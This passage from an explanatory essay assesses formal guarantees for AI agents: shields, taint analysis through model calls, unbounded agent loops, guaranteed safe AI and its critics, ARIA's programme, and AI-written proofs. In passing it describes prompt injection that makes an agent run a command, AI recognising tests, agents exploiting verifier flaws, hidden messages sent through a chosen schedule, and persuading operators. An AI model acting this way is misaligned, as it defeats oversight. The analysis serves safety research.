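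The result is sound if the extracted graph contains every transition the program can make and the program does not change the graph while running. It covers all the model's choices because the search follows every branch. Xavier and colleagues evaluated the tool on 18 workflows and found that more than half lacked a required human approval step, but they built the workflows themselves, so this does not show how common the flaw is in real products. The method can rule out little when a single step lets the model use any tool in any order, since the graph then permits every sequence.

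*Lean4Agent* (2026) can check richer properties, such as whether each step receives the information it needs. Its proofs assume that whenever a model call starts under the right conditions, its output meets the stated requirements. They can reveal mistakes in how a developer connected the steps, but they do not bound what happens if an output fails to meet those requirements.

#### Following data through the model

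*Taint analysis* marks data from untrusted sources and checks whether it can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a system command. It can follow data line by line through ordinary code, but not through a call to a language model. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the personal assistant OpenClaw. An attacker's message contained a command to read the password file. If the model turned the message into a tool call, the program ran the command.

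Xu and colleagues collected 8,119 pairs of model inputs and outputs and developed 25 labels for how an input appears in the output, such as word for word, as a summary, or as a yes-or-no decision. Three language models assign the labels. Four of the labels, including "ignored" and "policy refusal", mean that the input had no effect. The analysis drops an input if it has only labels of this kind, and otherwise assumes that the input can pass through.

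They tested the method on 353 pairs of an input and a dangerous operation, taken from 62 Python files. Human reviewers judged that an attacker's text could get through in 110 of them:

| Method | Dangerous pairs found | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Assume every input gets through | 100% | 31% |
| Ask a language model directly | 39–68% | 58–70% |
| Xu and colleagues | 88–94% | 70–74% |

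Only the first method is sound, and more than two thirds of its alerts are false. Xu and colleagues describe their method as sound relative to its labels, meaning that it is correct if the labels are. The figures for the most accurate version imply seven missed pairs, but the paper's error analysis lists 17. The labels also come from plausible everyday inputs, and a value written by an attacker may influence the model even where an ordinary value does not. The method is useful for finding vulnerabilities, but it cannot prove that an agent has none.

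#### Loops without an effective limit

Baheri and Wei's certificate covers a fixed number of calls, so it applies only if something stops the agent after that number. Many agent programs have no such limit. An assistant published by Nvidia calls the model again whenever the reply is empty or malformed, adding a corrective message to the transcript each time. Nothing limits the number of retries, so whether the loop ever ends depends on the model.

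*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches for such loops. It reconstructs the paths by which one model or tool call can lead to another, including paths hidden inside agent frameworks. It then checks whether a step limit, timeout or budget covers the whole loop. A limit on an inner loop does not count if the outer loop can restart it forever.

The tool found 340 candidates in 6,549 public repositories. A language model filtered out likely false alarms, leaving 74 reports. Manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. Most of the confirmed problems could run up large bills or tie up the model service.

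This search is not sound. On the same 340 candidates, three runs of the filter kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases. Hou and colleagues also reviewed alerts from two other methods and found seven real cases that their tool had missed. They looked only in the 264 projects where the tool had found a candidate, so the number missed elsewhere is unknown. A much simpler remedy is a counter outside the model's control that stops the agent after T calls, which gives a sound limit whatever loops the program contains.

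### Where the rules come from

Shields and program checks need someone to decide what the agent must not do. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives these rules with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method safety engineers use for aircraft and cars. The analyst lists the people a system affects and what each could lose, works out which behaviour would cause those losses, and writes requirements to prevent that behaviour.

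Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books an appointment at a sexual health clinic that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues, giving the appointment as the reason. Nobody attacked the system, and each tool worked correctly. The analysis leads to two rules:

- Data that is private to a recipient must never flow into an email to that person.
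- After every change to an event, the agent must immediately email each attendee.

Ray's result implies that a shield can enforce the first rule if the data carries reliable privacy labels. It can enforce only part of the second, because it can block every other call until the emails have gone out but cannot make the agent write them.

Doshi and colleagues modelled the calendar agent in Alloy, a tool that exhaustively checks all runs up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found a run that leaked private data when the model had no rules, but found none once the rules were added. Harmless runs were still possible under the rules. The check is sound for the model up to the chosen length, but it does not cover longer runs. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

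Such guarantees depend on who can set the labels. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) hide high-risk tools from the model until a trusted step has recorded an authorization, such as a confirmed recipient. They tested this on seven commercially hosted models with simulated tools, using 240 prompt injections per model. No model called a forbidden tool. With an earlier method that ignores authorization, every model called one in exactly 25% of the trials, the same share in which that method left the tool visible. The test therefore shows that hiding a tool works, but not much about how the models differ. The protection fails if an attacker can forge the authorization, and it doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after a genuine authorization.

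Turning a written requirement into a precise rule is unreliable. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 25 to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A shield that perfectly enforces a mistranslated rule can still allow the harm the requirement was meant to prevent. Dantas and colleagues also conclude that no existing approach is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the requirements and useful to the agent's user.

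Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with one narrow task, because it is hard to say precisely what a general-purpose agent must not do. For a calendar agent with three tools, an engineer can plausibly list the relevant facts, the possible results and the people who could lose something. For an agent that can browse the web, run code and write to anyone, the engineer would have to model far more of the world.

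## Could a model of the wider world support such guarantees for general AI?

Some researchers want to model that much of the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of powerful AI should have to back their safety claims with a proof or a reliable bound on the probability of harm. They consider tests insufficient, partly because a system could recognize a test and behave differently in it. Their framework, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components:

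- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

Reachability analysis is a special case. For the cruise control, the world model consists of the cars' equations and the box of starting states, the specification is the required gap, and the verifier is a tool such as CORA. The general framework also allows a whole set of world models, M, and lets each one assign probabilities to events. The guarantee is then a number p for which

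P(harm in model m) ≤ p, for every m in M

If M contains one model for each starting state and sequence of disturbances, and harm means entering the unsafe set, then p = 0 is the "verified" verdict.

The AI can remain a black box, so nobody has to analyze its billions of parameters. It might propose the next hour's schedule for a power grid, and the verifier would check that schedule before anyone carried it out. For that check, the world model has to predict what the schedule would do.

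### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels:

| Component | Lowest | In between | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 1: a trained black-box simulator<br>3: causal models that experts have fully audited<br>4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
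| Specification | 0: none | 2: plain language that a black-box AI interprets<br>3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for failures<br>8: testing with known coverage after a finite time<br>9: a sound bound on the probability of failure | 10: a sound bound with a proof that people can read |

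Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. The cruise control proof has a verifier at level 9 and a specification at level 3. Its world model is harder to place. Experts can audit the equations, as level 3 requires, but nobody has proved that they follow from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built models at level 4 or 5, which seems too high for a car whose brakes may be worn. The image generators that replaced the camera in the taxiing and braking studies are at level 1, so even a sound verifier can depend on a weak world model.

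Level 5 for the world model, which requires a guarantee to hold in every possible world, suits few properties. A sorting program can meet that standard because its specification mentions only its input and output. Harm to people can't be ruled out in this way, because even a sentence that seems harmless would set off a disaster in some conceivable world.

### When the model may be wrong

Developers can keep several candidate models and weight them by how well they fit the data. Suppose one model has a weight of 90% and predicts a 0.1% chance of failure, while another has a weight of 10% and predicts 5%. The combined estimate is 0.59%, mostly because of the less likely model. Averaging helps only if one of the candidates is close to the truth. Developers usually can't compute the weights exactly, but neural networks can approximate them.

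To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours without probabilities and requiring the verifier to check every one. Julian and Kochenderfer modelled pilots this way by letting accelerations vary within a range.

A developer can also put a number on the model's reliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

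(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model has a probability ε = 0.001 of making a wrong prediction at each step, the chance that it makes none is 95% over 50 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Keeping that chance at 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. By the 3/N rule, a developer would need about 300,000 steps without a wrong prediction to support that ε. The evidence would apply only to similar conditions, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create situations without precedent.

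The error rate can also rise because the AI chooses the actions. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves one plan in 100,000 because of a flaw in the world model. An agent that searches a million plans will find about ten of these, and it may well choose one, because plans that break a safety rule often perform better than plans that keep it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same problem for specifications, where a simple substitute for "harm" may work in normal situations but fail once an AI optimizes against it.

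### The objections

The best-known objections come from Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson at length and defends the framework.

Dickson objects that proving something about a model does not prove it about the world. Engineers verified that the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing, and a short circuit could still have stopped the computer. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. The AI threats that worry people most involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model accurately. He adds that even with a good model, an analyst would need detailed data about the starting state.

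Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification and maintains a widely used software testing tool, but thinks some papers claim too much for verification. He thinks the framework only moves the difficulty to showing that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent that effort on *threat modelling*, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why each problem would or wouldn't happen.

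Both criticize a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove that whatever they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because researchers don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

### How far the replies succeed

A good answer to the objection about starting data is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Reachability analysis already works this way, since it starts from a set of states rather than a single exact state.

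Short horizons are also less of a problem than Dickson suggests, at least for some systems. The published reply describes a design in which the verifier checks only that a simple backup controller could still make the system safe after the next two steps. If the check fails, the backup takes over immediately. For the car approaching a wall, the backup is full braking, and the barrier function identifies the states from which braking still works. But this design needs a backup that can undo or contain whatever the AI has started, and an agent that has published a file or sent an email has no such backup.

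For DNA, the reply proposes proving a narrower property. An analyst would check every protein in a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, rather than simulate a body. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus could not infect a human. Checking each pair requires modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane. Because the test over-approximates, it would also block some useful gene therapies. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving something even narrower, that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens.

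| Property | What the analyst must model | Harm that a proof would not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The machine refuses every sequence on a list | The machine's software and hardware | Pathogens missing from the list |
| The virus cannot enter human cells | Interactions between viral and human proteins | Toxins, or viruses that destroy crops |
| The DNA cannot harm anyone | Bodies, ecosystems and what people do with the DNA | None, if the model is right |

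The list seems achievable with existing methods. The cell-entry test would be much more valuable, but even according to the reply, it is beyond current capabilities. Neither would show that the DNA is safe, so Dickson's objection to the original claim stands.

The reply makes a similar concession about AI in general. It recommends the framework for areas with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains, with the aim of achieving broad coverage through many separate applications. It does not recommend the framework for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. This boundary is sensible, but it excludes the general-purpose assistants that many people already use.

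Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict their results, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weak because an agent needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses, and it can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the agent might do. The agent's knowledge may also be stored in parameters that nobody can interpret.

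Proponents respond to the claim that a world model only moves the difficulty by arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage over leaving assumptions hidden in training data, but threat modelling also puts assumptions in writing.

A formal model lets a computer check every combination of the listed events, which can reveal failures that people overlook, such as the repeated reversals of advice in the collision-avoidance system. This is worth the effort when the list of relevant events is nearly complete. For a general assistant, Hatfield-Dodds has the better argument, because the greatest danger probably comes from events that nobody listed.

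### Why a conservative model does not escape the problem

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all relevant effects of the AI and, "if feasible", to over-approximate them. A developer might be able to meet this requirement by making the model cautious enough.

Suppose an AI schedules a power grid and sends instructions to human operators. If the model allows the operators to respond in any way, one of them might switch off the protective equipment, so a blackout is reachable whatever the AI does, and the bound is valid but useless. If the model assumes that operators follow their procedures, the verifier may be able to prove a useful bound, but it won't cover an operator who misreads a message or one whom the AI persuades to break the rules.

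Intermediate assumptions, such as at most two operators making mistakes at once, give more useful bounds, but these are still conditional. Probabilities don't remove the condition either. Let p be the certified probability of harm and δ the probability that something the model excludes will happen. Then

P(harm) ≤ p + δ

If p is one in a million and δ is 1%, the total is 1.0001%, and a better proof can barely reduce it. The proof provides p, but δ has to be estimated from measurements and judgement. Centuries of physics support a small δ for the motion of a spacecraft, but there is little comparable evidence for how people behave when dealing with a new and persuasive AI.

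The AI's output can itself have effects that the model leaves out. If 1,024 schedules all satisfy the specification, the AI could send a hidden message of up to ten bits through its choice of schedule. The published reply suggests requiring a proof that the chosen solution is the only acceptable one. The AI could then only provide that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This would prevent hidden messages of this kind, but developers can only block the unmodeled effects they have thought of.

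### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple launched the programme and initially directed it. The original plan in early 2024 was to use AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that success would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a *gatekeeper* that checks its outputs. As of April 2025, nine teams were to develop methods for such guarantees (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

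The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a plan to train specialized AI systems to use its verification tools and moved £18 million to the tools themselves. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway.

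ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI capabilities might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection against capabilities that anyone can get through an ordinary chat service. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in its revised thesis (*Safeguarded AI*, May 2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

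ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Other teams are working on the foundations of world models. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, their task is to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write models that soundly over-approximate many kinds of application.

ARIA's programme page does not yet list a finished demonstration. The team on one project, about pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models, and is working with companies to develop and test applications. Ammann still wants to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices, but the programme ends in late 2027. ARIA's new focus means the programme will provide less evidence about whether modelling the physical world can succeed, though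 a failure of such modelling was not the reason for the change.

### What AI-written proofs change

Guarantees are much easier to establish for software because the definition of what each processor instruction does already provides a precise world model. The main obstacle used to be the labor required. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann notes that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years.

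AI has greatly reduced the work that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the method. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which run a program on many varied inputs and look for crashes. The researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could make the tested code fail. There are about 2 to the power of 537 million such inputs, so testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

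The proofs are about 180 million lines long, too many for anyone to read, but a proof checker can confirm them. During this work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

These results greatly weaken the argument that proofs take too much work, at least for software. They also matter for agents because a bound based on an agent's interface depends on the software that enforces it having no exploitable flaws. AI could make this much easier to prove.

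The proofs still depend on a specification and a model. A library that never crashes can return wrong answers, so correctness needs a separate proof. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard. The crash proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V processors. Most phones and servers use other processors, so their versions of the libraries need their own proofs. Hardware can also fail, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting its physical properties.

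Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proving, but objected that modelling and specification are harder. The 2026 results don't contradict him, because the researchers started with a precise definition of the processor and existing tests. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) likewise argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty shifts to specifications, models and assumptions. Ammann's thesis makes the same point and funds tools to help people inspect all three.

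AI may also speed up modelling. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes assistants that would draft parts of a world model and search for cases that contradict it. People would stay in charge, because a misaligned AI could write a model that hides a danger. But mistakes in a model are harder to detect than mistakes in a proof. A proof checker automatically rejects a faulty proof, so an AI can keep trying until it produces a valid one. A faulty model of how grid operators behave in an emergency may pass every check, and the error may go unnoticed until a real one occurs.
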